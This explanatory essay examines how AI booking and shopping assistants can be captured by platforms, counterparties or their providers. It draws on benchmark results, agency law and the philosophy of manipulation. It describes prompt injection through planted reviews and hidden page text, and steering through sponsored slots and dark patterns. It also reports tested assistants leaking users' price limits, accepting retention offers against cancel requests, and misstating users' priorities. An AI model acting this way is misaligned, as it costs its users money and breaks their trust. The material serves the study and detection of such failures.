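# When AI assistants serve the other side: capture by platforms and counterparties, and how it is detected

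## The assistant, its user and the parties who want something else

An AI assistant is a program, built around a language model, that carries out errands for a person, such as finding a flight, filling in a form, ordering groceries or writing to a hotel, and then reports back. Developers often call such a program an agent. The person who delegates the errand is the user, whom agency law (the law about people who act for others) would call the principal. Delegation spares the user the work of looking, but a user who hasn't looked is badly placed to judge whether the assistant looked well. The other parties involved have interests of their own. A shop wants a sale, a booking site often earns more from one sale than from another, and the company that runs the assistant has its own business. An assistant is captured when one of these other interests determines what it does, against the user's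 interest.

### How a delegated assistant works

*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026), a benchmark that tests assistants on simulated bookings, gives the assistant roughly what a real one would have. The assistant gets the user's request, a dated log of past preferences that serves as memory, and a private profile containing things like an address and a passport number. It is also told, for the whole errand, to take the cheapest option that meets the requirements, keep to the budget, ask before spending above a set amount, buy no extras that nobody requested, and share only the personal details that the service needs.

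From then on the assistant works in a loop. It reads the current page, picks one action, reads the result and picks the next. Liu allows five kinds of action: opening an option's details, asking the user a question, filling in the booking form, confirming the order, and reporting to the user, which ends the errand. Only confirming the order is binding. Commercial assistants can take more kinds of action, since many of them operate an ordinary web browser, but they work in the same loop.

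The assistant knows only the part of the market it has loaded, so if a site shows ten of ninety flights, the other eighty play no part in the choice until the assistant loads more pages. In 46% of Liu's test situations, the attribute the user cares about appears only on a details page, and an assistant that doesn't open that page has to guess. Leaving a field blank can also affect the purchase. In Liu's simulated checkout, an order that omits the extras field keeps any extra the page had preselected, as happens on real checkout pages.

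The language model also receives the user's request, the remembered preferences, the seller's description and a stranger's review as one stream of input. Developers mark which part is which and train their models to give the user's words precedence. This works much of the time, but it is learned behavior, and the model can get it wrong.

A bad choice by the assistant starts to cost the user money when they pay. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, is the most explicit payment arrangement so far. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that the user adds a card once, then reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase and approves it with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a substitute card number for that purchase, so neither the merchant nor the assistant receives the real one. This protects well against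 theft and unwanted purchases, but less well against a poor choice, because the user is approving an item the assistant has already picked. TechRadar's *ChatGPT can now buy things for you with your credit card* describes a demonstration that follows the same order, in which the assistant searches and presents a suitable item, and the user decides whether to buy it. Unless the assistant also shows the alternatives, the user approves without having seen them.

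### Three sources of pull

People write the pages and messages an assistant reads for their own reasons, which seldom include getting its user the best deal. In a flight search, the booking site writes the results page and chooses its order, the airline writes the fare description, and travellers, or people posing as travellers, write the reviews. These motives don't make the text false. Much of it is useful, and an assistant that ignored it could not book anything.

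The platform is the site or service through which the assistant acts. It decides what appears, in what order and with what defaults. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nine simulated online marketplaces, calls a platform "incentive-misaligned" for a given decision when pursuing the platform's objective, *V*, can favour an outcome that is not among the best ones under the user's objective, *U*. The definition applies to each decision separately. A site that ranks by commission will sometimes put the user's best option on top, and in those cases its ranking does the user no harm. Misalignment also requires no ill will or malfunction, since the site may be operating exactly as its designers intended.

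A counterparty is a person, firm or other AI agent with whom the assistant deals directly, such as a landlord, a hotel's reservations desk or a seller on a resale site. Unlike a results page, it can see what the assistant asks and shape its reply accordingly. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, an open-source simulation, puts agents for 100 customers in a market with agents for 300 businesses. The customers' agents search, ask the businesses about menus or parking, receive proposals and pay. Microsoft points to tools already on sale, among them Shopify Sidekick and Salesforce Einstein, that help merchants with operations and customer engagement. A company can be both platform and counterparty, as an airline is when it sells tickets on its own website.

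The provider is the company that runs the assistant. It influences the assistant before any page loads, because it trains or chooses the model and writes its underlying instructions, which users ordinarily do not see. It may also earn money from what the assistant does. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, a 2025 feature for buying inside ChatGPT, it charged merchants a small fee on each completed purchase and stated that the fee did not influence product results. The same announcement said that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had Instant Checkout enabled. The two statements are compatible, since the first concerns which product appears and the second who sells it, and OpenAI gave a better user experience as the reason for the ranking factor. Still, that factor favoured merchants who would pay the fee. Airlines have a related concern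 about providers. Marty St. George, the president of JetBlue, said in November 2026 that airlines worry in part that AI intermediaries could eventually seek compensation, according to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents* (2026).

### One request and three flights

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the cheapest nonstop flight under $400, and the booking site returns three results.

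| Flight | Price | Stops | Presentation | Against the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $310 | One | Ordinary listing | Cheapest, but not nonstop |
| B | $340 | None | Ordinary listing | The right answer |
| C | $395 | None | Sponsored, top-rated | Meets both limits, costs $55 more than B |

B is the user-optimal option because it best meets the user's request. A is a plain mistake that a user would notice on reading the itinerary. C is harder to catch because an assistant that books it can truthfully report a nonstop flight, within budget, with excellent reviews, and the user may well be pleased. The high rating is real information, but the user asked for the cheapest flight and gave no weight to ratings. Liu builds the simulated bookings around this kind of decoy, which meets the requirement, has the highest rating and costs 10 to 25% more than the right option. C costs about 16% more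 than B.

A *steering mechanism* is any feature by which the platform moves choices toward what it prefers, such as C's sponsored slot. Li and colleagues sort the common mechanisms into eight families. The site could rank B on its fourth page of results (preferential ranking). It could list C at $330 and add $65 of compulsory charges at checkout, so that C looks cheaper than B until the last step (drip pricing). It could strike out a higher "usual" price beside C, attach a badge, warn that two seats remain, or preselect travel insurance. The eighth family is friction, which makes some choices or corrections take more effort than others. The term covers both honest and dishonest features, including a truthful "Sponsored" label above C and an invented seat count.

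A *dark pattern* is an interface design that leads people into choices they did not intend. If the site ticks the insurance box in advance and words the option to decline as "No, I will risk losing my money", it uses two of them, a preselected extra and what designers call confirmshaming. The concept developed around human weaknesses such as haste and embarrassment, which an assistant may not share. But some dark patterns work without those weaknesses. For example, the preselected box works on an assistant that submits the form without unticking it.

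*Prompt injection* means placing text in a page or message so that an AI model reads it as an instruction. A review under flight C might contain, among remarks about legroom, a passage telling AI assistants to prefer C or to hand over personal details. The attack exploits the single stream of input described above. Anyone who can post a review can try it, not only the site or the airline. Li and colleagues distinguish attackers, who deliberately try to compromise the assistant, from misaligned platforms, such as a site that sells sponsored placement as it always has. A user who ends up on C pays $395 in either case.

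Seeing an assistant book C does not yet show that the sponsorship had anything to do with it. The assistant may have misread the price, or it may pick highly rated flights wherever it finds them. A *matched control* settles this by running the same task with the pressure removed and everything else unchanged: the same request, the same three flights at the same prices, but no sponsored slot. Because a language model can choose differently on different runs, testers repeat both versions many times and compare rates. Li and colleagues write *R*(*E*) for the share of runs in which the assistant picks the user-optimal option on platform *E*, and *R*(*E*₀) for the share in the control. The damage done by steering is then

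Δ = *R*(*E*₀) − *R*(*E*).

If a hypothetical assistant books B in 90 of 100 control runs and in 30 of 100 runs with the sponsored slot, Δ is 60 percentage points, and the slot caused the drop. If it books B in 30 of 100 runs in each version, Δ is zero, because the assistant chooses badly with or without the slot. The tester must know in advance that B is the right choice, which is easy with three flights and much harder on the open web.

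### What assistants can do in late 2026

The errand in the example is close to what companies now sell. OpenAI announced its personal agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026, and intends them for tasks such as travel arrangements, scheduling and budgeting, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Keverenge (2026) writes in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, keeps working after the user has left, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. Meta's competing agent, Muse, sends emails and books travel, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI unveils Dots as Meta's Muse reshapes AI assistant race* (2026).

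Buying is newer and more restricted. OpenAI's first attempt, Instant Checkout, struggled, and in June 2026 the company turned to a partnership with Visa, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). ChatGPT Wallet followed on 13 November, with American Express and Mastercard as further partners. It is initially limited to dots belonging to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States and requires a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). That check may not stay universal. The Paypers reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases entirely by setting spending limits, categories of goods or time periods in advance. In the flight example, a $400 limit would be a poor safeguard, because it would allow C and nobody would review the choice before payment.

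Whether an assistant may book at all increasingly depends on the airline. On 11 November United Airlines barred outside AI agents from booking, citing the risk of exposed credentials and unintended purchases and possible conflicts with federal rules. Henry Harteveldt, an aviation analyst quoted in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, suggested that United also wanted to keep control of the customer and avoid another powerful intermediary. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said, "I don't want to create another middleman." The ban covers making, changing and servicing tickets, applies even when the traveller supervises the assistant, and allows United to cancel such bookings without notice, according to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*. Southwest, by contrast, offers a ChatGPT plugin that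 searches and compares flights, though customers complete the purchase on Southwest's own site. Delta and American also make allowances for AI-assisted transactions.

These restrictions require a person to complete the booking, but the assistant still chooses which flights to recommend. A traveller who hears only about C and books it by hand still pays $55 too much. People probably also use assistants more for recommendations than for bookings. OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, many of them to compare products and decide what to buy, while The Wall Street Journal found that United has so far detected relatively few reservations by AI agents.

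Negotiating and cancelling are less settled. OpenAI is testing specialist dots with organisations in procurement and commercial contracting, which involve bargaining with suppliers, but this is some way from an assistant that haggles over a consumer's rent. Cancelling a subscription should need little more than a browser and the user's login. The evidence on how assistants cope with it comes from simulation. Liu includes 288 cancellation scenarios, in some of which the platform responds with a discount, an offer to pause the subscription and an exit survey.

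### Where "manipulation capture" comes from

The phrase "manipulation capture" comes from the first version of SovereignPA-Bench, which Liu published in July 2026. That version listed it as one of the risk components of a composite score, SovScore, but did not formally define it. Liu has since replaced the study under the same title, rebuilding the environment, the scenarios, the set of models and all the results from scratch, so the first version's numbers no longer count as evidence.

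The second version scores separate breaches that can be verified from an episode's log. The assistant commits a breach if it fails to place the order the user would have placed, passes on a personal detail the service did not need, shares one without the consent the user had asked it to seek, spends beyond its authority, or misreports what it did. A breach shows that the assistant failed the user, which is a weaker finding than capture because it leaves open whose interest prevailed. In the flight example, an assistant that books A has failed the user, as has one that books C, though nobody paid to promote A.

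## What counts as capture

Distinguishing capture from other failures requires a rule, which could plausibly be based on the result for the user, the user's instructions, the goal the assistant reasons from, or the duties a human agent would legally owe.

Some variants of the flight example show that these can occur separately. In the first, the airline selling B buys the sponsored slot, so the promoted flight is also the right one, and the assistant books it. In the second, nobody promotes anything, but the assistant misreads a price and books C at $395. In the third, the site displays a false warning that two seats remain on C, and the assistant believes the warning but still books B. In the fourth, the assistant tells a travel agent in writing that its user will pay up to $400, but still gets B for $330. In the last, the user asks the assistant to cancel a $12-a-month membership on the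 same site, and the assistant instead accepts six months at half price, which the user would have been glad to hear.

### The user ends up worse off

Judged by outcome, an assistant is captured when another party's influence leaves its user worse off. This fits what users care about, since someone who pays $395 for a $340 flight has lost $55 regardless of what happened inside the model. The definition also sensibly excludes several of the variants. The user loses nothing when B holds the sponsored slot, or when the assistant believes the seat warning and books B anyway. The misread price does cost the user $55, but no other party's influence caused the loss.

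The case of the revealed limit is harder to judge. The user paid $330, which is a good price compared with the listing. But the travel agent might have gone down to $310 if it had not known the user's limit, and we can't tell from a single booking what it would have accepted.

This kind of case is common in tests. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (Liu, 2026) had 17 language models bargain for simulated users against a scripted counterparty. Of the 13,755 agreements they reached, 48% involved at least one breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. In 29% of those, the user still did better than the limit they had set, so about one agreement in seven looked fine against the user's limit but contained a breach.

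### The assistant breaks an instruction

Under an instruction-based definition, an assistant is captured when it violates an instruction from the user. Anyone with the instructions and the log can check this without a theory of what is good for the user. Liu's booking tests count only violations of instructions the assistant received, so their verdicts are unambiguous. Liu acknowledges that the tests measure whether an assistant follows stated rules under pressure, not whether it would infer such rules by itself.

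Most users state few rules. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it should report back or whether it may delegate. A user who types only "book me a flight to Lisbon" also gives the assistant almost no rules to break, so a site could steer it to the most expensive seat without any breach. Conversely, Booking C, the misread price, breaks the instruction to take the cheapest flight, but nobody captured the assistant.

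Even a plain instruction needs interpreting. Liu's cancellation scenarios included two versions of the same obstructed process, both with the same request to cancel. When the user had also ruled out retention offers in advance, none of 1,343 runs ended with the assistant accepting a discount or a pause. When the user had not, 168 of 1,343 did, nearly all of them from three of the 17 models. Whether the assistant broke an instruction in those 168 runs depends on whether "please cancel" already means "and don't take a discount instead". Most people would probably think it does.

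### The assistant reasons from another party's goal

Judged by process, an assistant is captured when it reasons from the other party's goal, weighing the flights by what the site gains from each. This definition is perhaps closest to what the word suggests. It also explains why capture would matter beyond one booking, because an assistant that has adopted the site's goal will err in the site's favour on every later errand, whereas errors from misreading should not consistently favour either side. It also covers cases that a test of outcomes would miss. If the assistant books B because B is sponsored, the user gets the right flight, but for a reason that will fail as soon as someone else buys the slot.

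It is hard to tell what goal an assistant was pursuing. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, a request with two preferences, such as a lighter laptop and a longer battery life, and changed only their order. Of the products it had inspected, the model bought the one that was best on the first preference in 45 of 50 runs. When the researchers reversed the order, it bought the one that was best on the other preference in 41 of 50. In its written reasons, the model claimed that the user wanted to prioritise whatever came first, which the user had never said. Li and colleagues call this *objective drift*. The marketplace had a stake in these purchases, but the order of the preferences didn't benefit anyone, so an assistant can depart from its user's goal without adopting anyone else's.

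The process definition is also too narrow, because a site's ranking can decide the booking even when the assistant pursues the user's goal throughout. If the site puts B on its fourth page of results, an assistant that reads only the first page and picks the cheapest nonstop flight there will book C.

### The assistant breaches a duty

The law already sets out what people owe those they act for. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) traces fiduciary duties, the obligations of loyalty and care that come with a position of trust, back to Hammurabi's Code. The law applies these duties where one party, such as a doctor, trustee or lawyer, holds power over another who cannot spell out every step in a contract. The authoritative summary of American agency law is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. Kolt quotes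 its definition of agency as a fiduciary relationship in which one person agrees to act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control".

Under a duty-based definition, an assistant is captured when another party's influence leads it to breach a duty that a human agent would owe. A program can check much of this using Liu's negotiation logs.

| Duty | What the agent owes | A breach in the flight example | A related check or record in Liu's negotiation logs |
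|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | To put the principal's benefit first | Books C because the site earns more from it | An agreement worse than the user's limit |
| Obedience | To follow instructions and stay within its authority | Spends above the ask-first amount without asking | An agreement in the ask-first range without approval |
| Confidentiality | To keep the principal's private information private | Tells the travel agent about the $400 limit | The limit, or a sensitive or strategic fact, in a message to the counterparty |
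| Candour | To tell the principal what bears on their decisions | Reports C as the cheapest nonstop flight | A request to approve an amount the counterparty never offered (not scored as a breach) |
| Diligence | To do the work with reasonable effort | Never opens B's details page | No escalation when an institution stonewalls |

The duty definition counts revealing the user's limit as capture, because it breaches confidentiality whatever price the assistant got. The definition also works for vague requests, because the duties apply even when the user has said little. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, contrast loyalty with helpfulness, which emphasises following directions. Loyalty in agency law requires that all the benefits of the agent's actions go to the principal. This is far stricter than the check in Liu's logs, which an assistant passes whenever the deal is no worse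 than the user's limit, as it would with Flight C.

An assistant is not an agent in the Restatement's sense, because it is not a person and cannot agree to anything. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues against applying agency law directly to AI agents and instead uses it to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet. Agency law also secures loyalty partly by threatening disloyal agents with penalties, and Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that make hard-to-interpret decisions at great speed and scale. These points count against suing an assistant, but not against using an agent's duties as a standard for judging it.

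A more serious problem is that the duties cover too much. An assistant that misreads a price, like a lazy human agent, breaches the duty of diligence without serving anyone else.

The duties can also conflict, as in the case of the accepted discount. Benthall and Shekman describe a division in law between an obedience model of loyalty, under which the agent follows the principal's directions, and a best-interests model, under which it has more discretion to act for the principal's good. As an example of the best-interests model, they give an email provider that briefly keeps deleted messages in case the user deleted them by accident. The assistant should have cancelled the membership under the obedience model, but it might have a weak excuse under the best-interests model, weak because it could easily have asked the user. Benthall and Shekman also warn that what people do is a poor guide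 to their interests, since people often want a fiduciary where they cannot look after those interests themselves.

Related proposals apply these duties to the companies that build assistants. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, call an AI system loyal to the degree that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, make the remaining ones transparent and put users' interests first. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, would hold conversational agents to the standard of a lawyer or surgeon because people give them private information. Loyalty in this sense describes an assistant's design, while this section uses "capture" to describe a particular choice. An assistant designed to be loyal can still choose a sponsored option over a better one, and one with a built-in conflict of interest can still choose the better option. A definition of capture also needs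 the distinction Aguirre and colleagues draw between clear disloyalty, such as a poor choice that earns the developer a kickback, and cases where the user's interests are under-specified or the system merely falls short of satisfying them fully.

The definitions agree on few of the variants:

| Variant | Worse result | Broken instruction | Another party's goal | Breach of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
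| B is sponsored, assistant books B | No | No | Yes, if sponsorship was the reason | No breach visible in the log |
| Assistant misreads a price, books C | No, nobody influenced it | Yes | No | Diligence |
| Assistant believes seat warning, books B | No | No | No | Diligence, perhaps |
| Assistant reveals $400 limit, pays $330 | No, as far as anyone can tell | Only if told to keep it private | No | Confidentiality |
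| Assistant takes discount, user is glad | No | Yes, if "cancel" rules out offers | Unclear | Obedience |

### From "worse under pressure" to "captured"

An argument that an assistant was captured needs more steps than showing that it chose worse under pressure, though people often stop there. For flight C, the full argument is as follows.

1. With C in the sponsored slot, the assistant booked C.
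2. B was better for the user than C.
3. Without the slot, the assistant would have booked B.
4. C was in the slot because the site gains when people book C.
5. The user had not told the assistant to give the site's gain any weight.

So the site's interest decided the booking, against the user's interest and without the user's permission. The short version of the argument includes only the first two premises and leaves the rest implicit.

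One objection is that the assistant is incompetent and would have booked C anyway, which would make the third premise false. This happens often. Without pressure, the models in Liu's booking tests picked the right option in 13% to 93% of runs, depending on the model. Across all models, 11% of these unpressured runs ended with the pricier, top-rated decoy, and the figure rose to 12% when Liu added a sponsored label to the decoy. Someone who had seen only the sponsored runs would have counted twelve captures in every hundred bookings. Comparing them with the matched control meets the objection, because it shows that the label accounted for only about one of the twelve.

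Random variation also casts doubt on the third premise. Li and colleagues found 23 failed purchases in which the model had found the right product but dismissed it because it misread, forgot or misjudged a fact. These came from 19 combinations of model, task and condition, and in 13 of those the same model got the same task right on another attempt. A single booking of C is therefore weak evidence.

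A matched control also answers this objection, but only for rates. The hypothetical assistant whose bookings of B fell from 90 in 100 to 30 fails 70 times in 100 with the slot, and we would expect 10 of those failures without it. If the slot never helps, it causes about six in seven of the failures, but nobody can tell which individual failures it caused.

The user may also have had preferences they never stated. Perhaps this user likes highly rated flights and would have paid $55 more for one, in which case the second premise is false. A matched control cannot settle this, because the tester assumes in both versions that B is the right answer. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by stating all the requirements and preferences in each request. Exactly one product meets every requirement and is best on every preference, so the assistant doesn't have to guess how the user would weigh trade-offs.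 Few real requests are this complete or have one product that is best on every preference.

The control does, however, rule out the excuse that the assistant chose C because the user might care about ratings without saying so. The ratings are the same in both versions, so an assistant with that reason would choose C without the slot too. An assistant that books C only when the slot is there was not acting on that reason, even if the user does turn out to care about ratings.

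The control doesn't establish the fourth premise either, because removing the slot shows that it mattered but not why it was there. A badly designed page that hides B's price by accident would produce the same drop in bookings without serving anyone. In a simulation, the tester knows whose interest the slot serves because they built it. Li and colleagues choose the favoured products at random from those that aren't best for the user, so their marketplaces never promote the best product. On a real site, a tester would have to find out who pays for the slot, or check whether the assistant's choice changes when the sponsorship does.

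An assistant's incompetence does not seem to rule out capture, even when it fails because pressure made the task harder. If a site withholds $65 of charges until checkout, the assistant must open more pages and remember more figures, and a weak model may fail for that reason alone. But the site made the comparison harder because it gains when people get it wrong, and it gains here through the assistant's weakness. Similarly, a shopper who is bad at percentages has still lost money to a misleading discount.

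### Errors, flattery and injected text

An assistant can favour another party by mistake. Suppose its memory records that the user always flew with one airline, and it books that airline even though the user has since asked for the cheapest flight. The airline benefits, but it did nothing to cause the mistake, and the assistant would have made it even if the airline had no interest in the sale. The remedy is better handling of memory, not more resistance to pressure.

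*Sycophancy* is the tendency of language models to agree with whoever is talking to them. If a user says that C is surely the cheapest nonstop flight and the assistant agrees, the user gets bad advice, but only the user has influenced it. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, argue that the same trained tendency causes trouble when the assistant also talks to someone else. In their example, a seller sets a $12,000 minimum for a used car, the buyer offers $11,500 and threatens to walk away, and the seller's assistant agrees to $11,500. They call this adversarial sycophancy. Simply making the assistant less deferential would not fix the problem, because an assistant that resists everyone will also refuse its own user, which Li and Shi also count as a failure.

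Prompt injection is a method of influence that can result in capture. They often occur together, as when an assistant obeys a review that C's airline planted. But a prankster with no stake in any airline could plant a line telling assistants to pick the last flight on the page. An assistant that obeyed would have a security problem, but calling it captured would add little because it would not be serving a rival interest. Capture also happens without injection. Li and Shi contrast planted commands with the probing, flattery and false urgency in their tests, which work gradually and can produce partial failures, such as revealing that the seller seems motivated. A filter that removes commands from web pages would not stop these tactics.

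An assistant may also refuse to do something that would benefit its user. If it declines to invent a medical emergency to get a refund from an airline, the airline keeps the money, but the assistant is following a rule against lying and would also refuse if the user were claiming from an insurer or a neighbour. Riedl and Desai would train agents to be loyal except where the action breaks the law. Aguirre and colleagues discuss a harder case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a user has promised the same evening to his wife and to the secretary-general, and the assistant resolves the conflict by delaying the secretary-general's plane. They reply that true loyalty reflects the user's own values and manners, so a loyal assistant would consider other people because its user would.

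### A working definition

None of the definitions above is adequate alone, but each contributes to the one used here. An assistant is captured in a particular choice when the choice depends on another party's interest, goes against the user's current interest, and lacks the user's authorisation.

Dependence means that the assistant would have chosen differently if the other party had not had that interest or had not acted on it. The assistant need not adopt the other party's goal or know that the other party has one. This definition keeps the causal part of the outcome definition but drops the requirement for evidence about the assistant's reasoning.

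The user's *current* interest is what the user wants now, on the best evidence available when the assistant acts. That evidence is normally the request and any remembered preferences the user has not since changed. The assistant's choice is judged on the same evidence, regardless of how it turns out.

A user authorises another party's influence by knowingly accepting it, for instance by choosing a free assistant that books only with partner airlines. A clause in the terms of service is not enough. Aguirre and colleagues expect that companies required to declare conflicts of interest would either bury the declarations in documents nobody reads or display them so often that people stop noticing. Benthall and Shekman hold that consent alone does not discharge a fiduciary's duty, and that the interface should be designed so that when people consent, it is in their interest to do so. Authorisation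 matters most when the other party is the assistant's own provider.

Most of the variants are now easy to classify. When B is sponsored and the assistant books B, it has not acted against the user, so there is no capture, although a tester would be wise to make C the sponsored option and run the errand again. The misread price does not depend on anyone's interest. The false seat warning did not change any choice.

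Booking at $330 and revealing the user's limit were separate choices. The booking was fine as far as anyone can tell, but revealing the limit immediately weakened the user's position. If the travel agent asked for the limit in order to quote close to it, and the user had not allowed the assistant to share it, the assistant was captured when it answered. If the assistant volunteered the limit, it was careless.

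Accepting the discount is not capture if the user would have been glad of it, though the assistant exceeded its authority by not asking. In a real case, however, the assistant's only evidence of what the user wants is the request to cancel, and it should not treat a retention offer as a reason to think the user wants something else. Unless the user says otherwise, an observer should count the discount as against the user's interest.

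Under this definition, the other party need not have done anything wrong. A truthful, fairly labelled advertisement can capture an assistant that gives it more weight than the user wants.

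## Where business pressure ends and manipulation begins

An honest advertisement can capture an assistant, so a finding of capture doesn't show that the seller did anything wrong. Whether the seller manipulated anyone affects who should fix the problem. A regulator can order a site to stop inventing a shortage of seats. But newspapers and supermarkets have long sold clearly labelled slots to the highest bidder, and assistants will have to cope with sites that do the same.

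*Business pressure* is the influence firms ordinarily use to sell, such as offers, advertising, bargaining and persuasion, and some of it is unfair. *Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving the target or getting around its judgement instead of giving it reasons. This description is rough because philosophers have not agreed on a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) reports that writers typically distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion on one side and coercion on the other. In the entry's example, Irving fails to persuade Tonya with reasons and turns to charm, exaggeration, guilt, nagging or threatening to sulk. Most people would call these tactics manipulative, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

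Philosophers devised their tests for manipulation with human targets in mind. When a person delegates a task to an AI assistant, a page can influence the assistant, but the person bears any loss and may never have seen the page.

### Falsehood

The simplest test is whether the influence involves something false. The political theorist Robert Goodin held that manipulation is inherently deceptive and proposed asking whether the interference deceives people and whether it goes against what they would presumably want. An invented seat warning on Flight C does both. Checking for falsehood is also easy with assistants, because a tester can compare the page with the facts without knowing how the model works.

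People can manipulate each other without saying anything false, for example by nagging or guilt-tripping. A surgeon who wants a patient to accept an operation can mention the 90% survival rate instead of the equivalent 10% fatality rate, and some evidence suggests that more patients then agree. Treating every false statement as manipulation would also count too much. A site whose seat count is an hour out of date has made a false statement but probably hasn't manipulated anyone.

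Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) offers a broader version, in which beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal and a manipulator tries to make yours fall short of it. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. In the flight example, a traveller who dwells on C's badge and top rating and barely looks at B's price may hold no false beliefs, but their attention still falls short of the ideal.

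Philosophers disagree about whether the manipulator must regard the belief or emotion as faulty, as in Noggle's 1996 account, or whether it must actually be faulty. Suppose a travel agent sincerely thinks that highly rated flights are worth the extra money and pushes C for that reason. On Noggle's account, the agent is giving honest, if poor, advice. This account is harder to apply to a ranking program, which has no opinion about C, so we would have to ask what its designers thought.

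### Concealment

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if its targets aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This helps explain why people resent manipulation more than losing an argument. Someone deciding whether to go to a party can allow for a friend's wish that they come only if they know about it.

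The usual objection to the concealment test is that some manipulation is open. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. Defenders of the test can reply that open pressure is coercion if the target can't resist it, and that a target who could have resisted has acted on a bad reason. This reply is consistent, but it means that a blatant guilt trip isn't manipulative, which few people would accept. Other philosophers say that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, or at least deniable, but the teenager's intention is also obvious.

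When an assistant does the shopping, we also have to ask who the influence is hidden from. White text on a white background is invisible to the user but legible to an assistant that reads the page's code. Conversely, an assistant may see a "Sponsored" label but tell its user only that it found a nonstop flight for $395 with excellent reviews. The user's ignorance seems to matter more than the assistant's, because the user bears the loss and is the one who could object. But the seller is responsible for the white text, whereas the assistant failed to pass on a sponsorship that the seller had disclosed.

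Ranking by undisclosed commission is a clearer case of concealment, since neither the assistant nor the user can see why C comes first.

### Getting around judgement

Many writers say that manipulation bypasses reason, but this is hard to turn into a usable test. If bypassing means producing behaviour with no reasoning at all, as in popular stories about subliminal advertising, then none of Irving's tactics qualify. If it means any influence that isn't rational, then vivid warnings about smoking qualify, and so does dressing up for a job interview. On more recent accounts, manipulation must interfere with how people respond to reasons. Moti Gorin describes it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators use our capacity to reason to lead us astray, rather than bypassing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that there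 are many kinds of reasons, including moral reasons, prudential reasons and reasons as the person sees them, and that these accounts leave unclear which kind manipulation must interfere with.

It is unclear what "judgement" means for a language model. If it means conscious deliberation, the test is useless in practice, because nobody knows how to tell whether a model deliberates consciously. If it means the reasoning that many models write out before they act, then a sponsored slot bypasses the model's judgement when it changes the booking without appearing in that reasoning. But written reasoning is poor evidence of what decided the choice. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, attributed to users a priority that they had never expressed. A model may write about legroom when the slot swayed it, or mention a slot that had no effect on its choice.

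I think the most workable definition is based on sensitivity to reasons. An influence gets around an assistant's judgement if it changes the choice without changing any fact that bears on the user's request. This follows Gorin and Renzo, and it avoids much of the difficulty of deciding which reasons count, because the user has supplied them. When a user asks for the cheapest nonstop flight under $400, price and stops are reasons and position on the page is not. The matched control tests for this kind of manipulation fairly directly. If moving C to the top changes the booking while every price and itinerary stays the same, something other than the user's reasons caused the change.

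This version detects an effect but does not show that anyone caused it deliberately or carelessly. Reversing the order of two preferences in a request also changes what models buy, and a user who happens to mention battery life first is not manipulating them. It also works less well when the request is vague. If a user asks only for "a flight to Lisbon", a high position in the results might be a sensible clue to quality. Relying on position becomes a mistake once the assistant has reason to think it is for sale.

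Prompt injection is perhaps the closest real example of bypassing in the strict sense. A review includes an instruction for AI assistants to book flight C, and the assistant books it without being given any reason to prefer it. This could also be called deception, because the assistant treats a stranger's text as if it came from the user, much as a clerk might obey a forged memo. It counts as manipulation under either description.

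Preselected insurance is a less clear case. The philosopher Joel Rudinow described a man who fakes suicidal intentions to get into a psychiatric ward. He fools a police officer, who brings him in. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but hospital rules oblige her to admit him, so he gets his way by arranging her situation. A preselected box can influence an assistant in a similar way, whatever the assistant believes about insurance. Some philosophers call both deception and this kind of influence manipulation, while Claudia Mills reserves the word for influence that changes how the target sees the choice.

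### Exploiting a weakness

Rudinow defines manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This covers guilt trips, which work on people who are prone to guilt, so it avoids the main objections to the falsehood and concealment tests. It also applies to language models, whose weaknesses can include obeying text that looks like an instruction, agreeing too easily with whoever is talking to them, and mistaking a page of results for the whole market.

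The word "supposed" implies that the manipulator has a weakness in mind. Someone who adds a countdown clock to a booking page is probably thinking of hurried people. If the clock also sways an assistant, either the assistant shares that human weakness or the designer has accidentally exploited a different one.

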